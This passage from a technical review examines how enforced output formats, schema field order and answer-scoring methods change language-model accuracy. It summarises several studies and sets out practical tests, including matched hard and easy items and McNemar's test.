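When forced to make the call, the model wrote only the function's inputs, and Fan attributes the collapse to the lack of space to reason before them. When the call was optional, GPT-4o-mini made it in only 8 of 100 responses and scored 57%. The larger GPT-4o wrote both text and a call in 70 of 100 responses and also scored 57%, about the same as in free text.

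Letting GPT-4o-mini reason in one turn and make the call in the next raised its score to 59%. A developer who has to force a call on a hard problem should therefore let the model solve it first, either in an earlier turn or in hidden reasoning. Fan didn't test software that enforces a full schema token by token, so these results concern the calling interface more than masking.

#### Placeholders instead of answers

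Enforcing an XML grammar sharply lowered GPT-5.4-nano's score even though the format put the reasoning first. On the MATH-500 problems in Lee and colleagues' study, the model scored 88.9% in free text. Its score fell by 2.7 points when the prompt only requested XML and by 59.4 points when the grammar enforced it.

The model was writing placeholders, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in one answer field. Its responses also shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90. Enforcing a LaTeX grammar lowered the model's score by 28.7 points, while enforcing JSON raised it slightly.

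The XML grammar also banned the symbols < and > inside the reasoning and the answer, which makes inequalities awkward to write. That can't explain a loss of this size, because the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar. Lee and colleagues think that GPT-5.4-nano's training on structured output focused on JSON and did not carry over to other grammars. A syntax check would have missed the problem, because every response could follow the grammar and still contain no solution. Developers should test each enforced format separately, even for a model that handles JSON well.

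### Applying the constraint after free reasoning

*Thinking Before Constraining* turns on the constraint at a trigger token, and the choice of trigger can greatly affect accuracy. Allowing an opening brace to start the constraint sometimes cut off the reasoning, probably because mathematical notation often contains braces. On GSM8K, this lowered accuracy by more than 30% compared with using only the token that marks the end of the response.

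When the end token is the only trigger, the model finishes its reasoning, and the software then makes it add a JSON answer instead of stopping. This adds 5 to 20 tokens, and all the outputs in the study were valid. The researchers also had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, extract the answer from the same reasoning. On shuffled objects, Llama 3 8B scored 39.2% when it added the answer itself and 27.0% when Qwen3-32B extracted it. For Gemma 2 9B, the two scores differed by only about one point.

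Part of the gain comes from the schema's list of permitted answers. In one example, the model's reasoning ends with the name Helga, but the question asks for a letter. Because the schema accepts only letters, the model writes "A", the option for Helga.

The study also reports gains of up to 32% over CRANE on GSM-Symbolic. It argues that CRANE's grammar blocks useful functions such as rounding, even in intermediate expressions. But the researchers graded their own method's outputs by hand because some reference answers were faulty. They took CRANE's scores from its original paper, which used automatic grading, so the reported gap between the two methods is unreliable.

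#### Conditioning on a draft

Reddy and colleagues first let the model write a draft without the constraint, then apply the constraint in a second pass with that draft in context. The draft makes the required tokens more probable. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the average feasible mass rose from 0.71 to 0.88.

The table gives accuracy on MATH500, with a schema that puts a list of steps before the answer.

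| Model | Free draft | Constrained from the start | Constrained after a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.2% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.0% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

Drafting first helped even without a larger token limit. With a total limit of 900 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.2% when it split them between a draft and a final answer, and 28.6% when it used them all for constrained output. Raising the draft's limit from 256 to 2,048 tokens increased the score from 29.2% to 35.0%. The second pass added only about 13% to the time Qwen2.5-7B needed for the whole benchmark.

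In the four models that Reddy and colleagues examined, the second pass corrected at most 3.3% of wrong drafts. It also got 16% to 27% of the problems wrong when the draft was right.

### How much of the loss comes from masking

Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the loss on MATH500 to masking. Describing the schema in the prompt lowered their six models' scores by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 9 to 28. Lee and colleagues had found that most of the loss came from the prompt.

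The two studies used different models and schemas, which may explain part of the disagreement, but scoring may explain more. Copying a correct answer from the draft takes little reasoning, so failures at that stage suggest a problem other than reasoning. One possibility is that answers with LaTeX fractions or roots are hard to write correctly in JSON, where every backslash needs a second one.

Lee and colleagues had a related problem on the same benchmark: their automatic matching missed correct answers in some formats, which made the format tax look larger. They therefore had a language model judge whether answers were equivalent. Some of the loss that Reddy and colleagues attribute to masking could likewise come from how the answers were written or matched. A developer who sees a large drop after turning on enforcement should read a few dozen failures before concluding that the model reasons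 worse.

### When constraints raise accuracy

Constraints help most when an invalid output would be wrong anyway. In logical parsing, a model translates ordinary sentences into formal logic, and a theorem prover works out what follows from them. A missing bracket makes the whole translation useless, even if the rest is correct.

Banerjee and colleagues tested this on 203 problems from FOLIO, a reasoning dataset with expert translations. They counted how many translations the prover could parse and how many led to the right conclusion.

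| Model | Method | Readable by the prover | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Free output with reasoning | 54.2% | 18.7% |
| | Constrained | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| | CRANE | 75.9% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Free output with reasoning | 70.9% | 37.0% |
| | Constrained | 87.7% | 37.4% |
| | CRANE | 87.7% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Free output with reasoning | 57.1% | 32.0% |
| | Constrained | 86.2% | 39.4% |
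| | CRANE | 85.7% | 46.3% |

The constrained models could also reason here, because the grammar allows comments between the formulas. They wrote at least 549 tokens on average, compared with fewer than 40 on GSM-Symbolic. With the constraint, Qwen2.5-7B produced many more syntactically valid translations but hardly any more correct ones, so most of the newly valid ones must have had the wrong meaning.

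Reddy and colleagues saw an even larger effect on FOLIO. When they only described the grammar in the prompt, with or without examples, no model scored above 1%. With the grammar enforced, the models scored between 14.8% and 23.2%, and adding a draft first raised their scores to between 18.2% and 31.5%. Lee and colleagues report that Raspanti and colleagues (2025) also found that constraints can improve logical parsing by preventing malformed output.

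The same reasoning should apply to database queries and other code that a program has to run. To estimate how much enforcement could help, a developer can let the model write without it and count how many of the failures are syntax errors. If nearly all the outputs already run, enforcement can't add much.

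## Predicting blind spots and testing for them

Syntax checks can't catch an output that is well formed but wrong. Average accuracy doesn't help much either if most of the errors fall on inputs that rarely appear in the test. A blind spot is a class of inputs on which a model fails far more often than its average accuracy suggests. Developers can often predict one from the format and test for it in four steps:

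1. Find what the format makes the model commit to early, such as the first digit of a sum or the answer to a word problem.
2. Name the inputs on which that commitment depends on something the model hasn't written and may not be able to work out in one pass.
3. Collect those inputs, and pair each with an easy one that is as similar as possible but lacks the difficulty.
4. Run each candidate format on the same items and compare the results item by item.

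If a JSON form for invoices puts `total` before `items`, the model has to write the total before it has listed any amounts. The hard inputs are invoices that don't print a total. The matched easy inputs are the same invoices with the total printed, so the model only has to copy it. A gap between the two sets could just mean that the model adds badly, so the fourth step is needed. If the field order causes the gap, moving `total` to the end should narrow it.

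Predictions of this kind can be wrong. In Dalton's tests, the sums with long carry chains turned out to be the easiest. Some of those sums were less varied than the ones with shorter chains, so items predicted to be hard should vary in everything except the property being tested. Accuracy was at least 97.7% on two-digit sums and fell as the numbers got longer, so each sum predicted to be hard should be paired with an easy one of the same length.

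### How often a random test contains hard sums

Suppose a model adds two numbers in plain order with a lookahead of $L$ columns. Two random digits sum to 9 one time in ten, so the next $L$ columns all sum to 9 with probability $10^{-L}$. The leading digit then depends on a carry from outside the lookahead. (This assumes numbers with more than $L$ digits, and counts a missing leading digit as 0.) If the model gets a share $h$ of these hard cases right and makes no other mistakes, its accuracy on the leading digit is

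$$A = 1 - 10^{-L}(1-h).$$

The table shows what happens if the model guesses on the hard cases, so that $h$ is 50%.

| Lookahead | Hard cases in 1,000 random sums | Accuracy on the hard cases | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 10 | 50% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 99.95% |

In a test of 1,000 sums, a model with a lookahead of two makes about five mistakes, which a developer could easily dismiss as random slips. With a lookahead of three, there is a 37% chance that the test contains no hard case.

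A test set targeted at hard cases can be much smaller. If the model fails on a share $f$ of these cases, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires testing $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1-f)$ of them.

| Failure rate on hard cases | Targeted sums needed | Random sums needed, lookahead of two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | About 600 |
| 10% | 29 | About 3,000 |
| 1% | 299 | About 30,000 |

A test set needs enough hard items to compare the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on easy items, because one failure doesn't establish a blind spot. An accuracy of 80% on 100 items has a margin of error of about 8 points, and on 400 items the margin is about 4 points. Sets of 100 sums were enough for Baeumel and colleagues because the gaps they found were at least 13 points.

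For a suspected lookahead of two, a matched set could contain sums like these:

| Sum | Digit sums (hundreds, tens, units) | Carry into the thousands | Are two columns enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 445 + 555 = 1000 | 9, 9, 10 | 1 | No |
| 445 + 565 = 1010 | 9, 10, 10 | 1 | Yes |
| 445 + 554 = 999 | 9, 9, 9 | 0 | No |
| 445 + 544 = 989 | 9, 8, 9 | 0 | Yes |

The first two sums match each other in number of carries and answer length, as do the last two. The set needs hard sums both with and without a carry, because a model that always added a carry would get the first sum right and the third wrong. For a model with three-digit tokens, the critical columns should lie just after a token boundary.

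To estimate accuracy in use from a targeted test set, the developer has to weight the results on hard and easy inputs by how often each kind occurs. The numbers in real inputs are rarely uniformly distributed, so it is better to count the hard cases in a sample of those inputs than to rely on $10^{-L}$ as their frequency.

### Valid outputs with the wrong contents

When a program reads the output, a test has to measure whether the program can use it as well as whether the answer is right. Ray compared output modes on the same models and the same problems. In the main run, three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters each answered 1,000 problems in five modes, which gave 15,000 responses. The problems came from templates with known answers and covered arithmetic, joining letters, tracking objects, Boolean logic and choosing a tool. Ray recorded these measures separately:

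- Schema validity is the share of outputs that parse and fit the schema.
- Answer accuracy is the share with the right answer.
- Executable accuracy is the share that a task-specific checker accepts as correct.
- The wrong-valid-schema rate is the share that fit the schema but fail the check of their contents.

| Mode | Valid | Right answer | Executable and right | Valid but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
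| JSON requested in the prompt | 61.5% | 19.7% | 12.0% | 49.5% |
| Answer-only JSON schema enforced | 100.0% | 11.0% | 11.0% | 88.9% |

Ray's constraint tax is calculated like the format tax, except that gains count as zero and the baseline can be JSON that the prompt requests but nothing enforces. Against that baseline, enforcement lowered answer accuracy by 8.7 points but executable accuracy by only 1 point, because the requested JSON often contained a right answer in an unusable form. In arithmetic, answer accuracy fell from 32.2% to 5.3%, while executable accuracy rose from 3.3% to 5.3%.

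The change in the kind of error may matter more than either loss. A program can detect malformed JSON and try again, but a valid object with a wrong value passes the same check.

A second test isolated this problem. Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries, and every output was valid whether or not Ray enforced the schema. Executable accuracy was 91.5% without enforcement and 48.0% with it. In one case, the model turned a request for a 30-minute meeting into a valid entry for 180 minutes.

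In 102 of the 104 failures under enforcement, the duration was the only wrong field. This suggests a fault in how the model or the decoding software handled that field, rather than a general loss of reasoning. Ray doesn't identify the cause, but the pattern shows why a test should score each field separately.

In the main run, accuracy on two of the five kinds of problem was at most 0.5% in both modes, too low to reveal a loss in accuracy. The run was also limited because the enforced schema had room only for an answer. In a smaller follow-up with four models, accuracy was 26.8% with that schema, 31.5% with JSON requested in the prompt, 36.5% with a schema that included a field for reasoning, and 40.7% when the model solved the problem before any constraint applied.

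The effect also varied between models. Enforcement improved SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy, but that model's score changed when Ray ran it on different decoding software. Qwen2.5-3B, the largest model tested, lost 15.3 points. These results justify testing small models carefully, but they are weak evidence of how much accuracy current large models would lose.

### Sensitivity to minor formatting

Any comparison of two formats also involves small choices of punctuation, spacing and labels. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much these choices affected earlier models. They kept the instructions and solved examples the same on 53 tasks and varied only details such as capital letters, separators and the numbering of options. Among ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst was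 7.5 points, and for LLaMA-2-13B the gap reached 76 points.

The best format for one model was often not the best for another. When either LLaMA-2 13B or LLaMA-2 70B outscored the other by at least 2 points, switching to another format put the other model ahead by at least 2 points about 14% of the time.

Later models still have the problem. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, tried 30 characters as the separator between solved examples in a prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the choice of character changed the scores of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by 18 to 29 points. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?".

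The gap for GPT-4o exaggerates its usual sensitivity. It averaged 69.3% over all 30 characters, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. The gap between best and worst also tends to grow as researchers try more formats. A developer who only wants to avoid bad separators has an easier task, since line breaks worked well. Naming the separator in the prompt also helped, raising Qwen2.5-7B's score by 14.2 points.

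By contrast, *PromptPrism* (2025) reports no statistically significant effect from changing delimiters, although moving whole parts of the prompt did affect performance. The two studies changed different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

Training on several formats may reduce sensitivity to format. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) tests this with multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions of the same questions. But work reviewed in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions still do worse with valid phrasings they did not see in training.

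A practical way to compare two formats is to write several minor variants of each. If results differ as much among the variants of one format as they do between the two formats, the test hasn't shown that the choice between them matters.

### How scoring can create or hide an effect

Some apparent sensitivity to prompt templates comes from how answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when answers were scored by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the options. When a language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

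Reliable scoring doesn't always require a language model. On mathematics problems, a conventional program scored answers about as well as the judge because it could recognize equivalent expressions.

When Lee and colleagues switched from automatic matching to a judge, the average loss on mathematics fell from 10.1 points to 6.6. The matching program had missed correct answers in 3.3% of free-text responses but 10.5% of Markdown responses. For example, it rejected "10%" when the reference answer was 10.

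Small details of scoring can have similar effects:

- One program described in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. It would read the German number 1.000, which means one thousand, as 1.
- *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU was 61.5% when the space before an answer letter was a separate token and 63.9% when the space and letter formed one token.
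- *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a search pattern failed to find an answer in 97.6% of one small EuroLLM model's responses to ARC-Challenge, but in none from a larger EuroLLM model.

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, found the same problem when the prompt requested JSON. Phi-4 began 85.3% of its JSON responses with a Markdown code marker. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of its responses, and accuracy was 0.7%. The choice among five formats had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-72B.

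Accuracy closely tracked the share of readable outputs across all the models and tasks, partly because the program marked every unreadable output as wrong. Mehta also limited responses to 24 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, so the study is more informative about readability than about how format affects reasoning.

Scoring can hide failures too. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 that the scoring program can't read. Its accuracy is 60% if unreadable answers count as wrong. Leaving them out, as in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), raises accuracy to 75%. Replacing each with a random choice, as in *ABCD* (2026), raises it to 65% on average for questions with four options. The last two rules make little difference when nearly all responses are readable, but they can make a format that often breaks the output look better than it is.

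A lenient fallback can also hide formatting failures. When Fan's program couldn't read the JSON, it took the last number in the response. This is a reasonable way to measure mathematical ability, but having no parsing failures under that rule doesn't mean every output would have worked in an application.

Developers can avoid most of these problems by saving the raw outputs and scoring them twice, once with the parser they will use in production and once with a lenient judge. If a loss appears only under the production parser, the answers are right but the program can't read them, and changing the parser may be enough. A person should read a sample of the responses where the two scores differ.

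### Comparing formats on the same items

Even with good scoring, an average can hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people check answers to 300 questions, each asked with all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was correct with some templates and incorrect with others.

McNemar's test uses these changes to compare two formats. Suppose a model answers 200 questions in both free text and JSON:

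| | JSON right | JSON wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Free text right | 150 | 24 |
| Free text wrong | 10 | 16 |

Free text scores 174 out of 200, or 87%, and JSON scores 160, or 80%. The test ignores the 166 questions on which the formats agree, because they don't favour either one. If format made no difference, the other 34 should split about evenly. With $b$ for the questions that only free text gets right and $c$ for those that only JSON gets right, the version in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) is

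$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|24-10|-1)^2}{34} = 4.97.$$

This is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, and corresponds to a p-value of about 0.026. Treating the scores as coming from two separate sets of 200 questions would give a p-value of about 0.06. The paired test is more sensitive here because some questions are hard in either format, and pairing removes the effect of that shared difficulty.

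The same 7-point gap would not be significant if the model answered 40 questions correctly only in free text and 26 only in JSON, because the test statistic would be 2.56. A developer therefore needs the result for each question, not just the two averages.

With few disagreements, an exact version of the test is better. It calculates how often fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the disagreements did. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses it to compare two models, and the Python library described in *evalci* (2026) uses it for fewer than 25 disagreements.

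A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that two formats are equally good. For example, the 9-point gap between free text and JSON mode in Fan's test of GPT-4o-mini wasn't significant (p = 0.12), but it could still be real. When developers compare many formats, some differences will also be significant by chance.

Random sampling also changes answers. In Mehta's study, repeating a question five times in the same format produced more than one answer in 42.3% of cases. Running one format twice shows how many answers change by chance.

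To test for a blind spot, a developer should apply McNemar's test to the hard and easy items separately. On hard items that only one format gets right, the format that removes the blind spot should usually be the correct one. It should make little difference on easy items. If it helps equally on both, the predicted mechanism probably isn't the reason for the improvement.

### What to test for each format

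The last column of the table gives the strength of the evidence. "Deployed" means researchers confirmed the failure in released models, and "small" means they showed it only in small models trained for an experiment. "Inferred" means the prediction follows from how the format works but still needs a direct test.

| Format choice | Predicted failure | Test | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
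| Sum in plain order, without steps | Wrong digit when the columns to its right sum to 9 | Matched sums with and without such columns | Written steps or a calculator | Deployed |
| Reversed digits requested in a prompt | More errors on all kinds of sums | The same sums in both orders | Plain order with written steps | Deployed |
| Long product, without steps | Wrong middle digits | Accuracy for each digit | Written steps | Small |
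| Digits grouped from the left | Errors when the answer is longer than both numbers | The same sums with and without commas | Commas that group digits from the right | Deployed |
| Position encoding that doesn't mark matching columns | Errors on numbers longer than those in training | Longer numbers, with several training runs | Position coupling or Abacus embeddings | Small |
| Sorted list, without steps | Errors when numbers are close together | Lists of close and widely spaced numbers | Several training runs, each tested on close numbers | Small |
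| Path written from the start | Wrong first move when the goal is far away | The same question with longer paths | Working back from the goal first | Deployed |
| Answer before reasoning | Errors on problems with several dependent steps | The same questions in both orders | Reasoning first | Deployed |
| Long schema with a low token limit | Unfinished answers to hard problems | Share of responses that reach the limit | Shorter schema or higher limit | Deployed |
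| Enforced schema | Valid output with wrong values | Accuracy for each field, with and without enforcement | Solving first and formatting afterwards | Deployed |
| `total` field before `items` | Total that doesn't match the items | The same invoices with and without a printed total | `total` last, or calculated by a program | Inferred |
| Fixed list of permitted values | Wrong value that begins like the answer the model would have written | Inputs whose natural answer is missing from the list but begins like an entry | An "other" option, or labels that begin differently | Inferred |
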